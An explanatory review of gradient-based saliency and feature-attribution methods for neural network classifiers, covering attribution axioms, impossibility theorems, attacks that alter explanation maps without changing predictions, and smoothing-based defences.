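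Two of these were central. First, if the input and baseline differ in just one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The gradient fails this in the saturated example. Second, two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however their insides are arranged. For example, these two formulas always agree:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
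- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both at the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score back through the layers by special rules, each give different answers for the two.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* compares more than twenty methods in this way. Part of its comparison looks like this, where "depends" means that the property holds only for some networks or versions of the method:

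| Method | Complete | A lone changed feature gets credit | An unused feature gets zero | Same function, same attribution | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with sign | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient × input | depends | depends | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exact Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | depends | yes |
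| Guided Backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no |

Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The gradient has this property only if it keeps its sign. Two models with derivatives of 2 and −2 add up to a model with a derivative of 0, but the absolute values of their derivatives add up to 4.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by switching the features from baseline to input one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output, and averaging over every possible order. They have every property in the table, as Integrated Gradients does, but the two methods can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, which limits the result, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example,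 call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

They did argue that Integrated Gradients is special among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, because only the straight path always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper gives four sets of axioms, each of which does single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Anyone who accepts one of those sets is committed to Integrated Gradients, but the axioms are poorly suited to some questions, such as how the network behaves near the input.

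### Contribution and local sensitivity pull apart

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the problem with a function of two inputs. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At the points (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), the second formula applies, so the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives:

- (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), which puts x₂ first
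- (4, 4) at (2, 2), a tie
- (10, 6) at (4, 4), which puts x₁ first

The ranking changes because the path to each point has a different share of its length in the lower region, where x₂ has the larger weight. Each answer correctly describes how the output grew from zero, but the first is wrong about the effect of slightly changing an input.

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no saliency map can avoid this conflict for every network made of linear pieces. Such a network has one set of weights and one constant in each piece. They call a map "weakly dependent" on the input if it stays the same throughout a piece, as the gradient does, and "complete" if the output can be recovered from the map and the input. Completeness in this sense is a looser requirement than adding up to the change in score. No map can have both properties for every such network, because a piece with D inputs has D weights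 and a constant, and the map has only D numbers to describe them.

Their solution gives some of the credit to the biases. In the saturated example at x = 2, this assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant 1 in the formula and none to x. That describes the linear piece around x = 2 exactly, but it doesn't explain why the output is higher than it was at x = 0.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

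Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked how much a user can learn from feature attributions about a model's behaviour near an input in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk of default, and an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk. The user sees only the attribution for income and has to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether the predicted risk rises or falls with income near the applicant's current income.

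They judged any decision rule by two success rates: how often it accepts the first hypothesis when the first is true, and how often it rejects the first when the second is true. Each rate is the rule's lowest across all models that fit the hypothesis in question. Guessing always gives two rates that add up to 100%. For example, tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and always rejecting gives 0% and 100%.

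Their main theorem is that for any attribution method that is both complete and linear, the two rates can't add up to more than that. This covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods. (Linear here has a narrower meaning than in the table: if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then each feature's attribution must be the one it would get from its own function alone.)

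The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple bent line further away. Moderately large ReLU networks are rich enough. Linear models aren't, and for them the attributions do reveal the behaviour.

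A small example shows why the theorem holds. Take one feature with a baseline of 0 and a present value of 2, and compare two models:

- A(x) = x/2
- B(x) = 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1)

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness forces both attributions to be 1. Yet near x = 2, A is rising and B is falling, so the user can't tell from an attribution of 1 whether increasing x will raise or lower the output. Models can also behave identically near the input but have different attributions. The model C(x) = 3 − x is identical to B everywhere above 1, but its attribution is −2. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since a model can add one such function for each of them.

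The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues gave two replies to this objection. In one, they analysed a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve, at the input x = 1. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign from the derivative between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight standard data sets. Five were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were image sets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 objects. They trained ten networks on each and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To get the true answers, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 shifted copies. They then tested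 whether the attributions could predict two things:

1. whether raising or lowering the feature would give the higher output on average
2. whether shifting the feature moved the output unusually far, which matters for detecting a spurious feature

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average feature values than with one of minimum values, but both were often close to guessing. The plain gradient, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data sets. On the image data sets, every method was about as good as guessing.

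The image result is also a reason for caution about gradient maps. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always correctly indicates whether a model responds to a feature if the changes are small enough, but a shift of up to 10% of a pixel's range was evidently too large for these networks. They suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, so their gradients stayed accurate over larger changes. The image test used ten individual pixels per example, while someone looking at a heat map usually cares about a whole region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments don't show how well a gradient map would predict the effect of changing an ear or a wheel.

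Integrated Gradients still accounts for how the input's score differs from the baseline's, but it is a mistake to use that account to predict what a change would do, as researchers sometimes do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But a value can also be zero because a feature's effects cancel out between the baseline and the input.

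### Running the network again

For questions about a specific change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the network. To test whether a model uses a feature, a user can pick n random values for it near its present one and see whether the output moves. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the output would move by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, the test detects that with probability

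1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where L is a limit on how steep the model can be. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a detection rate of about 92%.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that the user varies together. For ten watermark pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for one suspected watermark but not for every patch of every photograph. A gradient map takes one backward pass and needs no prior suspicion, so it could still help users decide which regions to test. The limit L is also a weak point, since users rarely know how steep a deep network can be.

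### Correlated features

Another theorem concerns retraining the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) covers strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model. Either feature can largely replace the other, so one training run may produce a model that relies on income and the next a model that relies on the ratio.

They proved that if retraining can reverse the order of two features in this way, no ranking of the features can have all three of these properties:

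- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is higher.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of features, without ties.

The proof is short. A complete ranking must put income either above or below the ratio. A stable ranking keeps the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer.

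"Complete" and "faithful" have other meanings elsewhere in the field. "Complete" often means that attributions add up to a change in the score, but it doesn't mean that here. "Faithful" here requires only that the ranking match the attributions, which may themselves misrepresent what the model relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is about how little complete and linear attributions reveal. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because Integrated Gradients has both.

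The theorem covers global importance scores, which give each feature one non-negative number for a whole model, such as the average size of the feature's SHAP values or Integrated Gradients over a data set. It does not cover a gradient map of one photograph for one trained network. It would cover an average of such maps over many photographs if retraining could reverse the importance ranking of two neighbouring pixels, whose values are usually highly correlated.

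In a survey of 77 public data sets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They propose training the model at least 25 times with different random seeds and averaging the attributions, which brought reversals below 1%. Interchangeable features then rank equally. The averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may not match the one model a bank uses.

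## Can the map change while the prediction stays the same?

The map can change while the prediction stays the same, sometimes very easily. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) require any attribution method to give similar attributions when a small change to the input doesn't affect the decision. Gradient maps often fail this test. Altering the network can also change the map for the same photograph. For some related methods, storing the pixel values differently is enough to change the map.

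### Adding one function to every class score

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so raising every score by 5 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the same is true of adding any function g(x) of the image to every score. But the gradient of each score then shifts by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

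Suppose the score in the three-pixel network is the dog score, and we add g(x) = 10x₃ to every class's score. At x = (3, 1, 0.5), the gradient of the dog score changes from (2, −3, −1) to (2, −3, 9), and the map changes from (2, 3, 1) to (2, 3, 9). The third pixel was the faintest in the map and is now the brightest, but the network classifies every image as before.

This matters even if nobody tampers with the network, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and is therefore the same for every g. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single class score and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

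### Do probabilities or score differences solve the problem?

The probabilities don't depend on g, so neither do their gradients. The price, as in the fireboat example, is that these gradients nearly vanish when the network is confident. For the logarithm of the probability of class c, the gradient is

∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_j p_j ∇S_j,

which is the gradient of that class's score minus the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. If p_c is close to 1, the average consists almost entirely of ∇S_c and the two terms cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can easily swamp gradients this small. The map also mixes in the gradients of the other classes.

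Subtracting one class score from another also removes g, and the result doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. But the user has to choose the second class, and the map then shows what favours, for example, "dog" over "wolf". A network with 1,000 classes has 999 such maps for a single label. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) addresses the same weakness in Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the outputs of a late convolutional layer, weighted by their averaged gradients. Grad-CAM normally starts from one class score, and *DiffGradCAM* proposes using the network's full decision instead.

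These remedies deal only with a function that is the same for all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss changes by at most ε, but its derivatives can change by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the probability barely changes, while a derivative can change by 10.

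### Training a network to give misleading maps

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained three standard ImageNet networks a little further to change their maps. They added a penalty to the usual loss that was small only when the map looked the way they wanted. In one version, the map had to highlight the frame of the picture, whatever the picture contained. The networks trained to fool Grad-CAM did so on 82% to 97% of 10,000 new images. All three networks trained to fool layer-wise relevance propagation also gave misleading gradient maps at a late layer, on 67% to 88% of the images. Only one of the three networks trained to fool Grad-CAM also gave misleading gradient maps at that layer.

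In another version, they tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures containing both. When they targeted maps made by relevance propagation, the swap worked about 95% of the time in one network, about a third of the time in another and never in the last. Across all versions, the networks' accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

The new maps could be accurate if the extra training had changed what the networks relied on. Heo and colleagues tested this on one network by removing pixels in order of importance. Removing the pixels that the original map ranked highest reduced the performance of the original and altered networks almost equally. Removing those that the new map ranked highest reduced performance less than removing pixels at random. So the altered network still relied on much the same pixels as before, even though its map highlighted different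 ones.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why the map can change while the prediction stays the same. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and most small steps away from a photograph lead to something no camera would produce. Training fixes the network's output on realistic images but not its slope in those other directions, and the gradient includes those slopes too. They proved that, if the data have far fewer dimensions than the input, any classifier has a counterpart with the same outputs on all the data and almost any chosen gradient map.

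The simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. That term is zero for every real applicant, so all decisions stay the same, but the gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look negligible. Taking the gradient of a probability instead of the score would not help, because the two models differ only on applicants who don't exist. An auditor who changed the gender on an application and ran the model again would still find the discrimination.

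Anders and colleagues did the same to image classifiers, training them so that their maps showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. As a defence, they propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the loan example, this gives about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, and gender again has the largest value. For images, the directions that lie along the data have to be estimated, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They describe the estimation as computationally demanding and difficult for ImageNet.

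A related trick works against LIME and SHAP, which query the model on unrealistic inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real data but not on those queries, so that its explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

### Why do ordinary maps have any structure?

If the gradient of a class score can be anything, it is puzzling that ordinary networks give maps in which one can often make out the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores also describe, without anyone having intended it, what images of each class look like. We can define a probability density for images of class c as

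p(x | c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. If all classes are equally common and share the same Z, Bayes' rule turns these densities back into the softmax probabilities, so this reading is consistent with the classifier. The gradient of the dog score is then the gradient of log p(x | dog). It gives the direction in which the picture would become more typical of dogs, according to the network. Adding g to every score changes this implied density but not the classification.

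They hypothesise that maps have structure to the extent that the implied density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied how well the two matched. One network used score matching, which fits a density through its derivatives alone. This method adds a penalty to the loss: the sum of the class score's second derivatives over the inputs, plus half the squared length of its gradient. Keeping the penalty low on real images places them near peaks of the implied density. Another network used a reversed version, which makes the fit worse, and another penalised only the length of the gradient.

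To judge the implied densities, they generated images by raising a class score step by step and had a separate network classify the results.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The maps changed in line with the hypothesis. They followed the objects more clearly with score matching or the gradient penalty, and were noisiest with reversed score matching. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured how well the network still classified the images. Accuracy fell least for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks.

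Those networks might simply cope better with damaged images, so the researchers repeated the test on the ordinary network, using maps from all four networks. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own map did, which casts doubt on using a network's own gradient to explain it.

The evidence for the density explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect on the maps. The gradient penalty does no explicit density modelling, yet it produced more recognisable images than score matching, so the effect may come from making the function smoother. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher implied density than real ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce a good density. The loss of 5.8 points of accuracy is not inevitable. With weaker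 penalties, a score-matched network reached 75.37%, and the separate network correctly classified 85.64% of the score-matched network's generated images.

They advise practitioners to avoid class-score gradients for explaining classifiers, or else to use networks trained with one of the two penalties.

### Changing the photograph slightly

Someone who can't alter the network may still be able to alter the photograph, and a very small alteration can change the map. In the three-pixel network at x = (3, 1, 0.01), the second hidden unit is barely on, the score is 3.99 and the map is (2, 3, 1). Lowering x₃ to −0.01 switches the unit off. The score rises by only 0.01, to 4, but the map becomes (2, 2, 0). A large network has so many units that some will be close to switching for almost any photograph.

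In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and searched for small changes that would alter the map but not the label. They limited the change to each pixel value, for instance to 8 brightness levels. They adjusted the pixels in 300 small steps to dim the map's brightest points, move its centre as far as possible or brighten a chosen region. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the highlight to a cloud above it.

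Saliency maps can change even without a deliberate attack. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the map came from gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the map mostly stayed the same under random noise, but deliberate attacks could shift it. A ranking of individual pixels is therefore much less reliable than the general location of a bright area. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

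Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. They adjusted the photograph x to minimise

‖h(x) − h_target‖² + γ‖F(x) − F(x₀)‖²,

where h is the map, F is the network's output, x₀ is the original photograph and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. In another, the map contained the words "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked six attribution methods, with 100 photographs for each. All the labels stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

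### Curvature and smoothing

A function's gradient changes quickly where the function is strongly curved. If δ is a small change to the image, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues used a simple model to show why images are so vulnerable: S = q(wᵀx), where q is a curved function and w is a vector of weights with Euclidean length 1. If every pixel value moves by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, wᵀx changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For D equal weights, that sum is √D, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and about 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528. Many invisible pixel changes can therefore add up to a large change in wᵀx. Consistent with this, they found CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet images.

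This model can't explain the whole effect, because all its derivatives change in the same proportion. The map therefore keeps its pattern, and the same step also changes the score. But in deeper networks, across 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changed the map fastest tended to be nearly at right angles to the one that changed the score fastest, which lets an attacker alter one without much affecting the other.

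Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. The images that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attack moves the image along this surface. Where the surface is flat, the gradient's direction stays the same, but where it bends sharply, a small move changes that direction a lot. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that an attacker can make the change in the map arbitrarily large, but a given ReLU network has finitely many flat pieces, so the change has a maximum.

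The remedy is to round off the creases. When computing the map, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)),

which approaches the ReLU for large β and bends more gently for small β. They proved that the change in the direction of the gradient is at most βC times the distance moved along the surface, where C depends on the network's weights. Lowering β therefore lowers the limit on what an attack can do. In practice, a β of about 1 worked well and brought back maps close to the originals.

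With softplus at β = 1, the three-pixel network gives the same map to two decimal places, (1.76, 2.26, 0.50), at x₃ = 0.01 and x₃ = −0.01. SmoothGrad protects about as well, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, one for each noisy copy, while softplus needs only one. Both methods were also harder to fool when the attacker knew about them. But the softplus map contains the derivatives of a smoothed copy of the network, so it matches neither (2, 3, 1) nor (2, 2, 0), the correct maps for the network that makes the decisions.

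### Attacks and guarantees since 2025

The early attacks needed the network's weights, but Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, use only its predictions and maps. They find the class that the network ranks second for a photograph, take an image that it confidently assigns to that class, and faintly blend the values of that image's most highlighted pixels into the photograph, without a step-by-step search.

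They also compared the attack with random noise. Blending in the top tenth of the values at a strength of 3% changed the gradient maps of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, by 48.9%, measured as the total difference divided by the total of the original map. Gaussian noise at the matching setting changed them by 40.1%, so the attack added little. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the attack changed the maps by 49.8% and the noise by 23.6%. The predicted class's confidence moved by about one percentage point. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends targeted attacks to CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, again without changing its predictions.

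In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) describe a defense that gives guarantees for individual pixels. They make 100 noisy copies of a photograph, compute a map for each and label the top K% of pixels in each map as important and the rest as unimportant. They certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it gets the same label in more than 75% of noisy copies. The pixel then keeps that label in the smoothed map under any change to the photograph smaller than a certain size.

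Anani and colleagues compared twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. With plain gradients computed at the pixel level, almost no pixels could be certified as stable. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, did best overall. But stability alone was a poor guide to quality. When they computed gradient maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, many pixels were certified, but only because the maps showed almost the same grid pattern every time.

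The guarantee also covers only very small changes. Its radius is usually 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Ghorbani's random test moved all 150,528 pixel values by 8 brightness levels, which is a distance of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### Shifting the pixel values

Software can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits in the first format and then made a copy for the second. The copy kept the same weights, but they adjusted the biases in its first layer to cancel the shift, so both networks gave the same output for every digit. They argue that a reliable attribution should also be the same for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

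Plain gradients pass, because adding a constant to a pixel doesn't affect how the score responds to changes in it, but gradient × input fails. In the three-pixel network, subtracting 1 from every pixel turns (3, 1, 0.5) into (2, 0, −0.5), and the second hidden unit becomes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + 1) to compensate. The gradient is still (2, −3, −1), but gradient × input changes from (6, −3, −0.5) to (4, 0, 0.5).

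For Integrated Gradients, whether the attributions change depends on the baseline. An all-zero baseline is black in the first format and white in the second, so the attributions change. In the three-pixel network, they go from (6, −2.33, −0.17) to (4, 0, 0.5), the values found earlier for a baseline with every pixel at 1. If the baseline is instead set to the lowest pixel value in the data, it is black in both formats and the attributions stay the same.

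Kindermans and colleagues then made this baseline fail too by adding a checkerboard pattern to every image. An image filled with the lowest value in the data no longer corresponded to black, and the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. These failures occur because the data shift but the baseline does not. Adding the same checkerboard to the black baseline would have preserved x − x′ and therefore the attributions. Gradient × input cannot be adjusted this way because zero is built into the method.

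### Is the map at fault, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient map is correct both before and after an attack, though their results could be read as showing that it is wrong. The map gives the network's sensitivity at one input. An attack changes the input, and the sensitivity at the new input is different. On this view, the network is fragile rather than the map, and a map that stayed the same would hide that fragility.

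This defence is correct about the derivatives, but it may not satisfy a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor needs to know which region matters in scans like this one, and a derivative that holds only for changes to this scan too small to see does not show that. The defence also does not apply to altered networks. When Srinivas and Fleuret add g to every score, the map changes but the probabilities stay identical for every image, so unstable predictions cannot explain the change.

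If unstable networks cause unstable maps, it makes sense to train the networks differently. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) argues that new explanation methods are not enough and that the models themselves must improve. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images to make predictions more stable, gave sparser maps but could make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training recovered that stability and kept most of the sparsity.

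## Why are the maps noisy, and what makes them sparse or sharp?

A raw gradient map of a photograph usually looks speckled, with bright pixels next to dark ones on the same patch of fur and isolated bright dots in the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network may depend on scattered pixels, in which case the speckle accurately shows an odd way of classifying. Alternatively, the derivatives may change so quickly from one image to the next that their values at any single image mean little.

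To look for the second effect, they tracked the red, green and blue derivatives of one pixel in a photograph while gradually adding random noise to the whole image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, too small for a person to see, and the network kept classifying the image correctly. The three derivatives still swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

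### Shattered gradients

As in the three-pixel network, the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off. In a deep network, the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the jumps lie very close together.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (*The Shattered Gradients Problem*, 2017) measured how closely the gradient at one input is related to the gradient at another. They began with networks that take one number as input and output one number, with random weights and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, because units switch on one after another as the input rises and each adds its own weight to the derivative. With 24 layers, the derivative resembled white noise, so its value at one input was almost no help in predicting its value at the next.

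The maps are noisy because a derivative in a ReLU network is a sum over paths, and different inputs activate different paths. Each active path runs from the input to the output through units that are all on, and contributes the product of its weights. Two inputs have similar derivatives to the extent that they share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are on for any given input and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so over L layers the shared fraction of paths is 1/2ᴸ. They proved that this is also the correlation between the two gradients. With ten layers, it is below 0.001.

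Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Combined with normalisation, these slow the decline in correlation to roughly 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth. When they tested 50-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, the common structure in the gradients had vanished from the plain networks but not from those with skip connections.

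These results are for networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The results also compare the same derivative at two inputs, whereas speckle is a contrast between neighbouring pixels in one map. The two are connected if small shifts of the image don't change the network's score. Sliding the photograph one pixel to the left then moves each derivative in the map one place to the left. If the gradients of the original and the shifted copy are unrelated at each position, neighbouring values within the original map must be unrelated too. Shifts leave a real network's score only approximately unchanged, so shattering is a plausible but unproven cause of speckle.

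### SmoothGrad

If the derivative at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points should be steadier. Smilkov and colleagues' method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages their gradients:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ),

where M is the gradient of the class score and each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The derivatives keep their signs in this formula. Someone who takes absolute values before averaging gets a different map, because positive and negative values no longer cancel.

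As the number of noisy copies grows, the SmoothGrad map approaches the gradient of a blurred network, which scores each image by averaging the original network's scores over noisy versions of that image. SmoothGrad therefore measures the average slope around the image. In the three-pixel network, lowering x₃ from 0.01 to −0.01 changed the gradient map from (2, 3, 1) to (2, 2, 0). With σ = 0.5, the SmoothGrad map changes only from (2.00, 2.50, 0.51) to (2.00, 2.49, 0.49), because the second unit is on in about half of the noisy copies either way.

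Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. They chose these settings by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. In a sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. Adding noise to the images during training also made the maps cleaner, and combining this training with SmoothGrad worked best.

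Other settings work better in other tests. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses questions about computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known. SmoothGrad performed best there with 300 copies and a noise level of 0.05, and its performance depended heavily on both settings.

The added noise can also push pixel values outside the range of a real image, for example making a black pixel darker than black. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), this leaves some noise in the map no matter how many copies are averaged. It puts the share due to these out-of-range values at up to 12.6% and proposes adapting the sampling to avoid them.

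Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argue that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expand it as a Taylor series and get the original gradient plus terms with higher derivatives, beginning with

(σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂²M/∂xⱼ².

But adding these terms does smooth the gradient. Its second derivative is negative at a peak and positive in a dip, so the extra term lowers peaks and fills dips, and the full series is the expansion of a Gaussian blur. The expansion is also a poor fit for ReLU networks. Within one linear piece, all the higher derivatives are zero, so the series would give no change. In the three-pixel network, the whole effect comes from noisy copies that land in a different piece. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have creases where the pieces meet, but reply that smooth functions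 can approximate them.

### VarGrad

VarGrad, introduced in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) as a counterpart to SmoothGrad, uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of each pixel's derivative instead of the average. It measures how much a pixel's influence varies under small changes to the image, regardless of how strong that influence is.

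Seo and colleagues make this point with their other, sounder result, that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient itself. Adding 100x₁ to the score would raise the derivative for x₁ by 100 in every noisy copy, so the variance would not change. For a linear classifier, VarGrad is zero everywhere, even though the classifier's weights are the clearest case of pixel importance.

In the three-pixel network at x = (3, 1, 0.5), again with σ = 0.5, VarGrad gives about (0.01, 0.19, 0.18). Pixel x₁ almost disappears because its derivative is 2 in nearly every copy. Pixel x₃ has the smallest derivative, but it is nearly as bright as x₂ because the second unit is close to switching.

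Seo and colleagues found that VarGrad's maps of photographs were especially sparse and looked comparable to those of other methods. They conjecture that higher derivatives may be related to good explanations. In the CLEVR-XAI test, VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad.

### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation works without added noise. At each ReLU, it passes the signal backward only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal is positive. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what activates a chosen unit deep in the network, so they blocked the signals from units that reduce its activation. They call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient, not a true gradient.

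A signal reaches a unit in the first layer only if a chain of active units with positive weights connects that unit to the score. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, points out that its maps therefore contain many more zeros than the gradient. The zeros make the picture cleaner, but they can hide pixels that matter. In the three-pixel network, Guided Backpropagation gives x₃ a value of 0, as the DeconvNet rule did, although the score depends on x₃.

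This method often produces sharper pictures than any other, with clear eyes, whiskers and edges. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that the pictures are sharp because the method partly reconstructs the photograph.

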